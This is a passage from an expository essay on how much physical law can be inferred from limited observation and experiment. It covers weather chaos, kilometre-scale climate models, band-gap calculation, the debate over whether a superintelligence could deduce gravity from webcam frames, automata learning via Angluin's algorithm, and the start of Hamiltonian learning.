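The Moon's motion gives an independent value. A body moving in a circle of radius r with period P accelerates towards the centre at 4π²r/P². The Moon's distance is 3.84 × 10⁸ metres and its period is 27.3 days, or 2.36 × 10⁶ seconds, so its acceleration is also 0.0027 m/s². In the *Principia* of 1687, Newton expressed this match in terms of distance: the Moon falls away from a straight path in one minute as far as a stone falls in one second, about 4.9 metres.

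The test needs only four measurements: the Earth's radius, the Moon's distance and period, and the acceleration of falling bodies, which Newton could take from pendulum experiments. Astronomers knew the Moon's distance as a multiple of the Earth's radius, so Newton needed the radius to convert it to an ordinary length. The test also relies on his proof that a sphere whose density depends only on depth attracts outside objects as if all its mass were at its centre, which lets the calculation treat the Earth's roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms as a single point.

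Two distances are not enough to establish an inverse-square law, but Newton also had the orbits of the planets and of Jupiter's and Saturn's moons. The law was still slightly inaccurate. Mercury's orbit rotates 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's law predicts. Einstein's general relativity accounted for the difference in 1915.

### Why small experiments are enough

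Tabletop experiments can reveal laws that hold for a planet partly because those laws are local. What happens next at a point depends only on conditions nearby, as in a cellular automaton. Air over Paris responds to the pressure of the air next to it, and air over Brazil affects it only through what lies between them. A laboratory can therefore isolate a small volume and still observe the complete law. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly across any distance, so it is not local, but general relativity replaced that theory with a local law.

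The laws also appear to be the same everywhere. Davis and Marcus list several rules that let a reasoner transfer a result from one situation to another without simulating either. For example, a mechanism that worked at home on Monday will work at the office on Tuesday, and a large pair of gears turns the same way as a small one. Physicists can check this uniformity over enormous distances. Light from hydrogen in remote galaxies has the same pattern of wavelengths as light from hydrogen in a laboratory, once physicists correct for the stretching of the light on its way.

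Finally, large-scale behaviour often depends on very little of the small-scale detail. A cubic millimetre of air at sea level contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules. If they move independently, that number typically varies by about its square root, which is less than one part in a hundred million of the total. The density is therefore steady enough for an engineer to measure and use without following any molecule. Coarse-graining air is an extremely good approximation, though not exact as it was for some automata.

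None of this was guaranteed. Mercury's orbit showed that a law can need correction outside the conditions in which people first tested it. In turbulent air, swirls of very different sizes affect one another, so it is hard to describe the large ones while ignoring the small ones.

### The equations of the atmosphere

In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed treating weather forecasting as a problem in physics. The central equation is Newton's second law applied to a small parcel of air:

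du/dt = −(1/ρ)∇p − 2Ω × u + g + F.

The left side is the acceleration of a parcel of air with velocity u. The terms on the right describe how air of density ρ accelerates from high pressure p towards low pressure, how the Earth's rotation Ω deflects it, how gravity g pulls it down and how friction F slows it. Other equations track mass, heat and water, and a gas law relates pressure, density and temperature. Scientists identified these rules through experiments on small amounts of matter and did not need a model of the whole atmosphere.

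Lewis Fry Richardson published the first attempt to run them in 1922. He calculated by hand how the pressure over central Europe would change in six hours and got a rise of 145 hectopascals, far more than any real atmosphere produces, when the measured pressure had hardly changed. His physics was essentially sound, but small imbalances between the measured winds and pressures had produced huge false waves in the calculation. Modern forecasters remove such imbalances before they start calculating.

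### Chaos and the two-week limit

Even with better data and faster computers, small errors in the initial conditions limit how far ahead the weather can be predicted. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simplified weather simulation partway through, typing in 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while, then diverged until the two had nothing in common. Systems this sensitive to their initial conditions are called chaotic, and predicting them far ahead fails even when their laws are fully known and contain nothing random.

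If a small error e₀ doubles every d days, then after t days it has grown to e₀ × 2^(t/d). With a doubling time of two days, each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the starting measurements adds 2 × log₂10, or about 6.6, days of useful forecast. On this reasoning, forecasters could predict as far ahead as they liked with accurate enough instruments.

Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere may not allow this, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. Suppose that an error takes τ days to spread from one size of weather system to the largest size, twice as big, and that the time for each earlier doubling in size is shorter by a factor of 0.63. A standard theory of turbulence gives that factor. An error that begins in arbitrarily small swirls then reaches the largest systems after

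τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) ≈ 2.7τ.

If τ is five days, the total is 13.5 days, however small the first error was. Five days is only illustrative, but meteorologists commonly put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks. Current models come fairly close. *2026年度戈登·贝尔气候建模奖发布，中国企业首次入围* (赵, 2026) reports that the Chinese weather model SD3 produces useful forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns ten days ahead.

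### The finest global models

Climate scientists mostly ask about averages over years, which can be predictable even when the weather on a given day is not. Their models divide the atmosphere and ocean into cells and apply the equations to each cell. Anything smaller than a cell needs an approximate formula, and for decades this included thunderstorms. Models with cells a few kilometres wide can represent large thunderstorms directly.

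Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, ran a model called ICON on 20,480 processors, about 85 per cent of the European supercomputer JUPITER. ICON follows energy, water and carbon through the air, oceans and land on a grid with 1.25-kilometre spacing. The table compares ICON with an American model from 2023, whose figures come from Klocke and colleagues, and with SD3, a 2026 finalist for the climate-modelling prize that ICON had won.

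| Model | Grid spacing | Coverage | Simulated days per day | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCREAM (2023) | 3.25 km | atmosphere and land | 458 | 32,768 |
| ICON (2025) | 1.25 km | atmosphere, land, ocean, vegetation and carbon | 145.7 | 20,480 |
| SD3 (2026) | 1.5 km | weather | 205.7 at its peak | 24,576 |

At this speed, ICON simulates about twelve years in a month. Most longer studies use larger cells. *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) reports that the European Union's Destination Earth programme simulates several decades at a spacing of 5 to 10 kilometres. The atmosphere model NICAM has run on a grid as fine as 220 metres, though Klocke and colleagues had no figures for its speed.

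ICON's state consists of about 8 × 10¹¹ numbers. This is a tiny summary of the planet, since an average cell of the model's atmosphere represents more than 10³³ molecules. Finer grids quickly require too much computation. Halving the grid spacing quadruples the number of air columns and requires time steps half as long, so the work grows eightfold. At this rate, a version of ICON with a one-metre grid would need about five months on JUPITER to simulate one second, even with no extra vertical layers.

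Finer cells also don't guarantee a correct result. Xiaotong Huang and colleagues tested six kilometre-scale models on the storms that flooded parts of East Asia in the summer of 2020. *50-megapixel Earth models view storm weather in unprecedented detail*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that the models reproduced where the rain fell, how long the storms lasted and how fast they moved. But the models shared several errors, producing too many storms that were too small and rained too hard.

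### Forecasts that do not solve the equations

A learned weather model is a neural network trained on records of past weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere, predicts the state some hours later, and uses that prediction as the input for its next step. Its program does not contain the equations of motion, but they usually influence its training, because the standard records, called reanalyses, use a physical model to fill the gaps between observations.

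Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes a model of this type, published in *Nature* in August 2026. The company trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 tropical storms, then tested it on storms from 2023 and 2024. On average, its three-day forecasts of a storm's path, strength and wind pattern were as accurate as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) reported that the model was also predicting storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts that season.

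The model takes less than a minute to produce a 15-day forecast on a single specialized chip, so forecasters can run it 1,000 times for the same storm. Because weather is chaotic, any single run will be wrong in its details. By counting how often each outcome occurs across the runs, forecasters can estimate the probability of the outcomes that matter, such as hurricane-force winds at a particular port.

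More surprisingly, the learned model accurately forecasts a hurricane's strength using grid cells 28 kilometres wide. Meteorologists had thought this required very fine grids, because the heat and moisture around a hurricane's core drive it. Google DeepMind writes that a version with 111-kilometre cells also performs well and that nobody fully understands why. Evidently, the coarse state of the atmosphere contains more information about a storm's future than forecasters could extract by solving the equations.

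### Questions that need no simulation

Davis and Marcus argue that simulation works best when the task is prediction, the starting state is fully known, the theory is good and the scales involved are not too different. The Earth as a whole fails on information and on scale. Many questions about it have easier answers, as one about its temperature shows. Sunlight reaches the Earth with a power of 1,361 watts per square metre, and the planet reflects about 30 per cent of it. A sphere's surface is four times the area of the disc that intercepts the light, so the Earth absorbs an average of 238 watts per square metre. If it radiates the same amount back to space, its temperature T satisfies

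238 = σT⁴,

where σ is a constant that physicists have measured in the laboratory. This gives 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. The average at the surface is about 15 °C, and the difference comes from gases that absorb outgoing heat. Nobody has to follow a single gust of wind to find this out. How much the planet will warm if carbon dioxide doubles is harder, mainly because the answer depends on how clouds respond, and that is one reason for building models like ICON.

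Knowledge from outside physics can also predict better than simulation. In an example from Davis and Marcus, someone who predicts a baseball pitch from estimates of the ball's angle and speed at release, allowing for errors in those estimates, will conclude that the ball could land almost anywhere. But anyone who knows how accurate professional pitchers are will correctly expect it to arrive near the batter. Similarly, a London gardener wondering whether it will freeze next July should consult records of past Julys rather than the equations of the atmosphere.

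For other questions, an approximate answer is enough. A child about to knock over a tower of blocks cares that it will fall but doesn't care where each block lands.

### Band gaps: a law that does not hand over the answer

Some questions sound just as modest but are hard to answer by calculation, even though physicists know the relevant law. One example is the band gap of a crystal, a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. The width of the gap determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. That width is a single number, and in principle it follows from the Schrödinger equation, which physicists have known since 1926.

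Every electron repels every other, so nobody can solve for them one at a time. The equation describes all N electrons together with a wavefunction, which has a value for every possible arrangement of them. If a program divides each of the three dimensions of space into K points, it has to store K³ᴺ values. The smallest repeating unit of table salt, one sodium and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. Even with only ten points in each dimension, the program would have to store 10⁸⁴ values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

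Physicists get around this by solving an easier problem. Density functional theory, which Walter Kohn and colleagues developed in the 1960s, replaces the wavefunction with the density of electrons at each point in space. Storing the density on the same grid takes 1,000 values instead of 10⁸⁴. The theory is exact in principle, but there is no known exact formula that a computer could use for one term, which accounts for the subtler effects of electrons on one another. The simplest approximation, LDA, treats the electrons around each point as if they belonged to a uniform gas. A more accurate method, GW, calculates how the other electrons screen the repulsion between any two.

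The running time of a typical LDA calculation grows as N³, and that of GW as N⁴. If LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons and both methods need the same basic amount of work per step, the times are as follows.

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Both methods run in polynomial time, but neither is reliably accurate. LDA often gives half the true band gap or less. In 2006, Mark van Schilfgaarde, Takao Kotani and Sergey Faleev published results from a thorough version of GW, which was much more accurate but still missed the gap of diamond by about 8 per cent and that of zinc oxide by about 11 per cent. Later methods have reduced such errors by including effects that GW leaves out, such as atomic vibrations. No practical method yet guarantees an error below one per cent for every material.

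A laboratory can measure the gap by shining light of different wavelengths on a sample and seeing which ones it absorbs. The measurement also captures the effects of the sample's impurities, defects, temperature and pressure. Someone who could solve the Schrödinger equation exactly would still need to find these out before calculating the gap of a particular piece of silicon. Calculation is most useful alongside experiments. Researchers use it to rule out most candidate materials before making any, or to study defects that are hard to observe.

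Some people think cases like this show that even a superintelligent AI would need laboratories. One reply is that 10⁸⁴ is what one crude method requires, and better methods might require less. Complexity theory mainly concerns fully general methods, as the solved tour of Sweden illustrates, and *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that it therefore sets no practical bound on what people or AI systems can do. This is a fair objection to any proof of impossibility, but it doesn't show that a fast and accurate method exists for a given material, and anyone who claims that one does has to find it.

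Physicists have found good methods for some cases that looked hopeless. The iron-molybdenum cofactor, a cluster of atoms in the enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen into ammonia, had become a standard example of a problem that might require a quantum computer. The Vanguard USA's *Chinese Team Wins 2026 ACM Gordon Bell Prize* (2026) reports that a Chinese team received the prize in November 2026 for solving a standard version of the problem on conventional supercomputers. Quantum computers are improving too. PR Newswire's *Cleveland Clinic, RIKEN and IBM Team Advance to Finals* (2026) describes a calculation on a protein system of 12,635 atoms, in which quantum processors handled certain parts and supercomputers assembled the results.

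Neural networks trained on density functional calculations can reproduce their results with a small fraction of the computation, so researchers can simulate larger pieces of material for longer. But a network trained only on those calculations also reproduces their errors. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 avoided this problem in 2020 by learning from measured protein structures. It predicts the shape of many proteins accurately without simulating how they fold, which had required too much computation for most proteins.

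AlphaFold's success doesn't automatically carry over to band gaps. Simpler classical models already captured much of how proteins fold, and the sequences of evolutionarily related proteins give clues to a protein's shape. A band gap depends more directly on the quantum behaviour of electrons, and a newly designed crystal has no such relatives. AlphaFold also needed training data from well over 100,000 protein structures that biologists had spent half a century determining in the laboratory.

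## Watching and experimenting: the falling apple and the sealed machine

A reasoner far more powerful than AlphaFold might need much less data, and one well-known argument holds that it would need almost none. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, made this argument in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*.

In the story, stars brighten and dim one at a time, about once a second, and over a month and a half they produce 4,194,304 binary digits. The people of this Earth, where the average IQ is 140, notice that the digits form a grid of 512 by 256 cells. After years of work, one of their two leading theories is that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Ten years later a second grid arrives, in which some of the objects have moved. By the fourth grid, they have worked out fairly well the physics of a universe they have never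 seen. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have general relativity as a "hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still rate Newton's theory higher. He adds that it might guess relativity from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

Yudkowsky invented both the message and the success in decoding it, so the story isn't evidence. Its characters also start with centuries of mathematics and physics. The claim about the apple relies instead on a count of information.

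### Counting bits

One bit of evidence doubles the odds of one hypothesis against another. If law A gives an observation probability p and law B gives it probability q, the observation provides log₂(p/q) bits in favour of A. In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky calculates that singling out one hypothesis among 100 million takes about 27 bits, since 2²⁷ is about 134 million. A test that a false hypothesis passes only once in a million times provides about 20 bits, so about a hundred false hypotheses of the 100 million would pass it.

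Evidence is also limited in how fast it can come in, since each bit a reasoner receives can remove, on average, at most half of the remaining probability. But a single webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, contains about 7.4 million bits, and three frames contain 22 million. If the laws of physics fit into a program of 10,000 bits, the three frames hold about 2,000 times as many bits as the program.

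Yudkowsky's benchmark for using all this information is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every program as a possible source of the observations. It gives a program L bits long an initial weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs start with more weight, and it discards programs whose output doesn't match the observations. No computer can carry it out, and Yudkowsky uses it only to show how far human scientists fall short of the limit.

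The count shows how much the frames could reveal at most. How much they do reveal depends on whether the rival laws predict different frames. If two laws give every frame the same probability, then p/q = 1 and the frames supply log₂1 = 0 bits towards choosing between them, however many pixels the camera has. A 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on is hardly better than a toy one, as the computational physicist who writes as titotal observed in a 2023 reply, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*

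### What three frames leave open

titotal grants that the first few frames would teach a great deal. If the apple has turned slightly between two frames, the marks near its centre have moved further than those near its edge, and some have disappeared on one side while others have come into view on the other. A clever observer could infer a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame shows that the apple is speeding up.

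Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second, its view is two metres high, and each pixel covers about four millimetres. Between the second and third frames, the apple falls about 11 millimetres, or 2.6 pixels, further than it did between the first and second. This difference is the only information about the acceleration in the three frames. Testing whether the acceleration is constant takes a fourth frame, because any three positions are consistent with some constant acceleration.

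Many laws fit the number. titotal's list includes a camera on a spaceship that accelerates steadily, ground that exerts a constant force on everything, an unseen property like electric charge, and a world in which objects speed up unless something stops them. Newton's law requires an object out of view that is some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in the picture. That assumption looks extravagant to a reasoner who sees only what is in the frame. A video of two apples would even seem to count against universal attraction, since they fall side by side without approaching each other.

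The apples attract each other, but far too weakly for a webcam to detect. Two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, pull on each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. Each accelerates at 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared and would move about a nanometre in ten seconds. titotal's figure for the acceleration is roughly ten times too small, but this doesn't affect the argument. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in 1798 by hanging small balls from a delicate balance next to lead balls of about 160 kilograms and shutting out draughts.

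The differences between the theories are also too small to detect. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre, an apple that falls two metres ends up 0.2 micrometres ahead of one that falls under a constant pull. A pixel is 20,000 times as large. Near the Earth's surface, relativity's corrections to Newton's theory are smaller than one part in a billion, or about a nanometre at most over two metres. Physicists found evidence for general relativity in places where the effects add up or gravity is stronger, such as Mercury's orbit and the edge of the Sun. The theory predicts that starlight passing the Sun's edge will bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian value. Astronomers photographed this effect from Brazil and Príncipe during the solar eclipse of 1919.

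The sample picture of an apple in titotal's reply came from a computer-generated video and the one of grass from 3D modelling software, and neither program contained Newton's law of gravitation, let alone Einstein's.

### Having a hypothesis and confirming it

Yudkowsky wrote only that relativity would be under consideration. titotal reads this as a claim that the reasoner would deduce relativity, because a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the right equations. The claim is easier to defend if it means only that relativity would be among the theories considered, but then the apple hardly matters. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, six decades before Einstein used it, and a reasoner that listed every short theory would have relativity on its list before it saw the first frame.

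A reasoner with limited memory can't list every hypothesis, but it has a useful middle ground between the two readings, which is to narrow the candidates to a number it can store. *Einstein's Arrogance* argues that Einstein must already have had enough evidence to pick out the right equations when he first wrote them down, and so had good reason to be confident before the eclipse. But a reasoner that can store a million hypotheses doesn't have to pick out one. Cutting 100 million candidates to a million takes about 7 bits of evidence instead of 27, and the other 20 bits are needed only to confirm which of the million is right. Readers of the essay also pointed out that theorists are often sure of theories that turn out to be wrong. Einstein may have been partly lucky, and we can't infer much from his success about how much evidence he had unless we also count the failures.

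How early relativity would appear on the list of candidate laws depends on how simple it is. Written as Rμν − ½Rgμν + Λgμν = κTμν, Einstein's equation is hardly longer than F = GmM/r², and a mind fluent in Riemann's geometry might find it just as natural. Anyone who already knew special relativity would have a further reason to think of it. However, the formula is much longer when its symbols are expanded, and neither theory is needed to describe the apple's fall. Two frames already fix the apple's velocity and narrow its next position to a few pixels, so a law of acceleration saves only a handful of bits in describing the third. The rule "falling things gain 2.6 pixels per frame" is enough to save all of those bits. By the standard of simplicity that Solomonoff induction uses, a longer law must make up for its extra length by shortening the description of something else.

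A better defence is that the frames contain evidence besides the apple's motion. Most of a frame's information concerns light, shadow, colour and the texture of materials, and apples could not exist in a world with only Newtonian mechanics. A reasoner that knew which simple laws lead to apples, grass and people who build webcams would have strong evidence about its own universe. titotal answers that a webcam reduces light to three colour values, far too few to recover a spectrum, and that the observer doesn't know the temperature of the light source or the density of the grass. Finding out which laws produce apples would also take an enormous amount of computing, because the reasoner would have to simulate each candidate law up to the scale of chemistry and biology. Even physicists who know the right law can't reliably calculate the band gap of a simple crystal.

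Objects of different weights fall at the same rate, as they would appear to do inside titotal's accelerating spaceship. In 1907, on his way to general relativity, Einstein took it as a principle that no experiment in a small enough region can distinguish gravity from acceleration. A thoughtful observer of two apples of different weights might well have the same idea. But by that principle, the observer could not confirm from video of the apples alone that there was a planet beneath them.

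### The time between data and conclusion

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a 2023 post by a computer scientist using the pseudonym OneManyNone, accepts for the sake of argument that three frames logically imply the law of gravity, but argues that even a superintelligence would not find the law from them. In the travelling salesman problem, the map supplies all the data, but finding the shortest trip may take longer than the age of the universe. Similarly, a mind that starts with no knowledge has to build its ideas one after another, and each step takes time. People and trained AI systems reason quickly because they reuse ideas they have already learned or, in people's case, inherited through evolution.

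By the post's own account, the comparison with the travelling salesman proves nothing about gravity, because nobody has defined "discover gravity" as a computational problem. The argument is therefore that some limit exists, with no estimate of where it lies. One reader replied that multiplication also has a maximum speed, but all of humanity would still lose a multiplication contest to a ZX81, a home computer from 1981. Another mentioned AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go to a superhuman standard from the rules alone. AlphaZero is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because its programmers gave it the rules and it could simulate millions of games.

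Two puzzles inspired by Yudkowsky's story give a small practical test. The setter published a binary file and asked readers to find the short program that had generated it. Readers solved the first puzzle quickly, because the file used a standard number format and each number was a simple function of two earlier ones. For the sequel, *Challenge*, the setter wrote a program of about the same length, using only basic operations on whole numbers, that took nearly ten minutes to run. The setter expected nobody to solve it. Readers had the program's complete output, but neighbouring numbers no longer had simple relations to build on, a property that cryptographers design programs to have.

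### A machine with hidden states

An observer who can act on a system can produce data that watching alone might not provide. Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, studied a simple version of this in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). He imagined a sealed machine with a finite number of internal states. The experimenter can press buttons and see an output, such as a lamp, but can't look inside. The machine's next state depends only on its current state and which button is pressed.

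Here is a machine with four states and two buttons, taken from Moore's paper with the labels changed:

| State | Lamp | State after button 0 | State after button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | D | C |
| B | off | A | C |
| C | off | D | D |
| D | on | B | B |

Suppose an experimenter has this table and finds the lamp off, so the machine is in A, B or C. Pressing 0 lights the lamp if the machine was in A or C, but either way it is now in D, and no later press can show which of the two it came from. Pressing 1 first leaves the lamp off for both A and B and puts the machine in C either way. So no single experiment can reveal the starting state in every case, even though for any two states, some experiment can tell them apart. The experimenter would need two identical machines in the same state, to press 0 on one and 1 on the other. Moore compared this loss of information with the uncertainty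 principle in quantum mechanics, although the machine involves no chance.

The experimenter loses the initial condition, but the law is in the table, and pressing 0 once shows which state the machine is in now.

Moore proved a second limit, on learning the machine's law. Any finite experiment on a machine would have given the same results on some other machine. For example, after a thousand presses, the experimenter can't rule out a machine that counts its presses and changes its behavior at the thousand-and-first. To identify a machine for certain, the experimenter must know the maximum number of states it could have. Even then, Moore's method works through an astronomical number of possibilities.

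### Angluin's algorithm

Slides by Maler and Mens trace a line from Moore's paper through work by E. Mark Gold in 1972 to the computer scientist Dana Angluin, who published an efficient method in 1987. Her learner can do two things:

- It can reset the machine, press any sequence of buttons and look at the lamp.
- It can propose a complete machine to a teacher who knows the real one. The teacher either accepts the proposal or supplies a counterexample, a sequence for which the proposed machine gives the wrong result.

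Lecture notes from Oxford, *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, work through an example of a machine with four states. The machine has buttons a and b, and its lamp is on when the number of b presses leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The learner knows only which buttons there are. It keeps a list of histories, which are sequences of presses that lead to different states, and a list of tests, which are sequences to press afterwards.

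1. At first, the only history is "no presses" and the only test is to look at the lamp. The lamp is off, and it stays off after a single a or b. The learner therefore proposes a machine with one state and a lamp that never lights. The teacher replies with the counterexample bbb.
2. The learner looks for the place where the proposal failed. If the first b had changed nothing, pressing bb from the start would have the same result as bbb. It doesn't: bb leaves the lamp off and bbb turns it on. So b leads to a second state, and the test bb distinguishes it from the first. The learner adds both to its lists.
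3. Under the tests it now has, the history bb looks the same as the start. The learner proposes two states, with b switching between them, and the lamp still never lights. The teacher gives bbb again. This time the mistake is in treating bb as the start, since one more b turns on the lamp after bb but not after a reset. The learner adds the history bb and the test b.
4. The history bbb matches none of the three states, because the lamp is already on, so it becomes the fourth. Another b gives the same results as the start, and a never changes anything. The learner proposes a machine with four states, and the teacher accepts it.

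The learner has identified the states entirely by their effects:

| History | Lamp now | After b | After bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| no presses | off | off | off |
| b | off | off | on |
| bb | off | on | off |
| bbb | on | off | off |

Every wrong proposal helps the learner discover at least one new state, so it needs at most m proposals for a machine with m states. With s buttons and counterexamples up to n presses long, it also makes at most about m²(1 + s) + m log₂n experiments. For 1,000 states, two buttons and counterexamples of 1,000 presses, that is about three million experiments. There are more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ different machines of that size, but the learner does not have to search through them, because each experiment fills in one cell of a table, as each observation did for a cellular automaton.

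The guarantee holds for machines that have finitely many states, always respond the same way to a given press in a given state, have a lamp that the learner can read without error, and return to the start on request. The largest assumption is that the learner has a teacher, since a physicist can't submit a theory to somebody who already knows the truth and get back a case in which it fails. *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* reports a proof that, even with a teacher, proposals without experiments are not enough to learn every such machine in polynomial time.

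Random tests can partly replace the teacher. If a proposal is wrong for more than one per cent of sequences, the chance that it passes 459 random tests is below one per cent. A learner that checks its proposals this way, with somewhat more tests for each later proposal, will probably find a machine that is approximately right. This meets the PAC standard but doesn't guarantee exact identification.

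### Machines without a reset button

Nobody can reset the weather or an economy. In 1989, Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire showed how to manage without a reset by using a homing sequence, a series of presses after which the experimenter can always work out from the lamp's behaviour which state the machine has reached. For Moore's machine, one press of 0 is enough. If the lamp goes from off to on, the machine is in D; if it stays off, the machine is in A; and if it goes from on to off, the machine is in B.

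A learner with a homing sequence runs a separate copy of Angluin's algorithm for each pattern the lamp can show. It presses the sequence, sees a pattern, performs one experiment for the matching copy, and then repeats the process. Each copy in effect has its own reset, because the same pattern always means the machine is in the same state. The learner doesn't know a homing sequence at first, so it guesses one. If two runs of the sequence show the same pattern but the machine then responds differently to the same test, the guess was wrong, and the learner adds that test to the end of the sequence. For a machine with m states, this can happen at most m − 1 times.

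The method assumes that the machine can get from every state to every other. If one press could break the machine for good, the learner couldn't try again. The learner also still needs a teacher to supply counterexamples. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* shows how to learn without a teacher when a random series of presses soon takes the machine through every state. The learner has then visited all the states, so a teacher would have no new ones to reveal.

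The number of states can be a poor guide to how hard a machine is to learn. In *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata*, Rivest and Schapire use the machine's diversity, which is the number of different tests, counting two tests as the same if they give the same result from every state. For example, a machine might have 40 switches in a ring, two buttons that turn the ring left or right, a third that flips the switch at the front, and a lamp that shows whether that switch is on. This machine has 2⁴⁰ states, about a trillion. But after any sequence of presses, the lamp shows either the original setting of one switch or its opposite, so there are only 80 different tests. When every press can be undone, as it can here, Rivest and Schapire's procedure learns the machine in time polynomial in the diversity.

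### Watching the machine instead

Now suppose someone else presses the buttons. The learner receives records of random sequences of presses, each with the lamp's final state, and must predict that state for new sequences drawn in the same way. Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest machine consistent with a given set of records is NP-hard. Prediction might still be easier, since a learner could predict well with a larger machine or without constructing one.

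Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant closed it in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, whose full version appeared in 1994. Their proof uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encode a message but only the owner of a secret key can decode it. An eavesdropper can encode random messages to produce any number of coded texts paired with their originals, and each pair is an example of the decoding rule. A learner that could use these examples to predict one bit of the original for new coded texts, even slightly better than by guessing, would break the code.

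Kearns and Valiant showed that a finite-state machine of modest size can do the decoding if each input also includes the results of some calculations that the eavesdropper can do in advance. An efficient method for learning all finite-state machines from random examples would therefore break RSA, a standard encryption system, and factor certain large numbers. This is true whatever form the learner uses to express its predictions.

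The result depends on those problems being hard. Most cryptographers believe they are hard for ordinary computers, but a large enough quantum computer could solve them. Like NP-hardness, the result applies only to methods that must work in every case, here for every machine and every source of examples.

Angluin's learner can learn the same machines that the observer can't. It can press sequences that would never turn up in the records, such as a coded text followed by deliberately wrong calculations, and see how the machine responds. Random tests can replace the teacher here, because the learner only needs to predict well. The problem then becomes feasible solely because the learner can choose the inputs. But in 1991 Angluin and Michael Kharitonov showed, again using cryptographic assumptions, that choosing inputs gives no such advantage in learning general Boolean formulas, which combine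 many yes-or-no inputs with "and", "or" and "not".

### The combination lock

Experiments can also fail for a simpler reason. Suppose a lock has two buttons, 0 and 1, and a secret 40-digit code. It opens if someone enters the whole code after a reset, but after one wrong digit it ignores every press until the next reset. An observer can see only whether the lock is open. The lock has just 42 states, one for each number of correct digits from 0 to 40 and one for a failed attempt.

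There are 2⁴⁰ codes, about 1.1 × 10¹². A failed attempt rules out one of them, which gives about 1.3 × 10⁻¹² bits of evidence. The untried codes all remain equally likely, so even a superior intelligence can do no better than try them in some order, which takes half of them on average. At one attempt per second, trying them all would take 35,000 years. An electronic lock that accepted a million attempts per second would open within 13 days, but each extra digit would double the time.

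This doesn't contradict Angluin's theorem, because her teacher would reveal the code. The learner would first propose a lock that never opens, and the only possible counterexample is a sequence that opens it. Without the teacher, a learner that tests its proposal on random sequences would almost certainly conclude that the lock never opens. By the PAC standard, its error would be only a trillionth, but it still wouldn't know the code.

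The difficulty disappears if the lock clicks after each correct digit. The experimenter tries 0. If there is no click, the digit is 1, and after a reset the experimenter enters the digits found so far and moves on to the next. Finding the whole code takes at most 40 failed attempts. The pendulum is more like the clicking lock, because changing the string's length by a centimetre measurably changes the period, so the experimenter doesn't have to get everything right before seeing an effect.

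## Quantum materials: interactions that can be learned where behaviour cannot be computed

Band gaps are hard to calculate because many electrons share one quantum state. Physicists often study the same difficulty in a simpler setting, using qubits, which are quantum systems with two basic states. An electron's spin is a qubit because measuring it along any direction gives either up or down. Many magnets behave like lattices of such spins, and quantum computers store their data in qubits.

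The three standard measurements on a qubit, X, Y and Z, test its spin along three perpendicular directions. Each gives +1 or −1. The result is usually random, so experimenters repeat the measurement on many identically prepared qubits and take the average, written ⟨X⟩, ⟨Y⟩ or ⟨Z⟩.

A full description of n qubits needs a number, called an amplitude, for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of ups and downs. A chain of 50 qubits has about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ amplitudes, which would fill roughly 18 petabytes of storage.

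The chain's law is much shorter. The Hamiltonian, H, is the mathematical object that states a quantum system's interactions and so fixes how it evolves. In most materials the interactions are local, meaning that each involves only a few neighbouring particles, and the Hamiltonian is a sum

H = λ₁E₁ + λ₂E₂ + … + λₘEₘ.

Each E stands for one kind of interaction at one place, such as X on qubit 7 multiplied by Z on qubit 8, and its coefficient λ gives the strength. If only neighbours in the chain interact, each of the 49 neighbouring pairs has 3 × 3 = 9 possible products. Each qubit can also have its own X, Y and Z terms. At most 9 × 49 + 3 × 50 = 591 coefficients therefore specify the whole law.

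| Qubits in the chain | Coefficients in the law | Amplitudes in a general state |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 111 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 591 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 300 | 3,591 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

Physicists call the task of estimating the coefficients from measurements Hamiltonian learning.

### Reading a coefficient from an early slope

Take a single qubit whose Hamiltonian is λZ, with λ unknown. An experimenter prepares it so that X is certain to give +1, waits for a time t and measures Y. The spin turns steadily around the Z direction, so the average is

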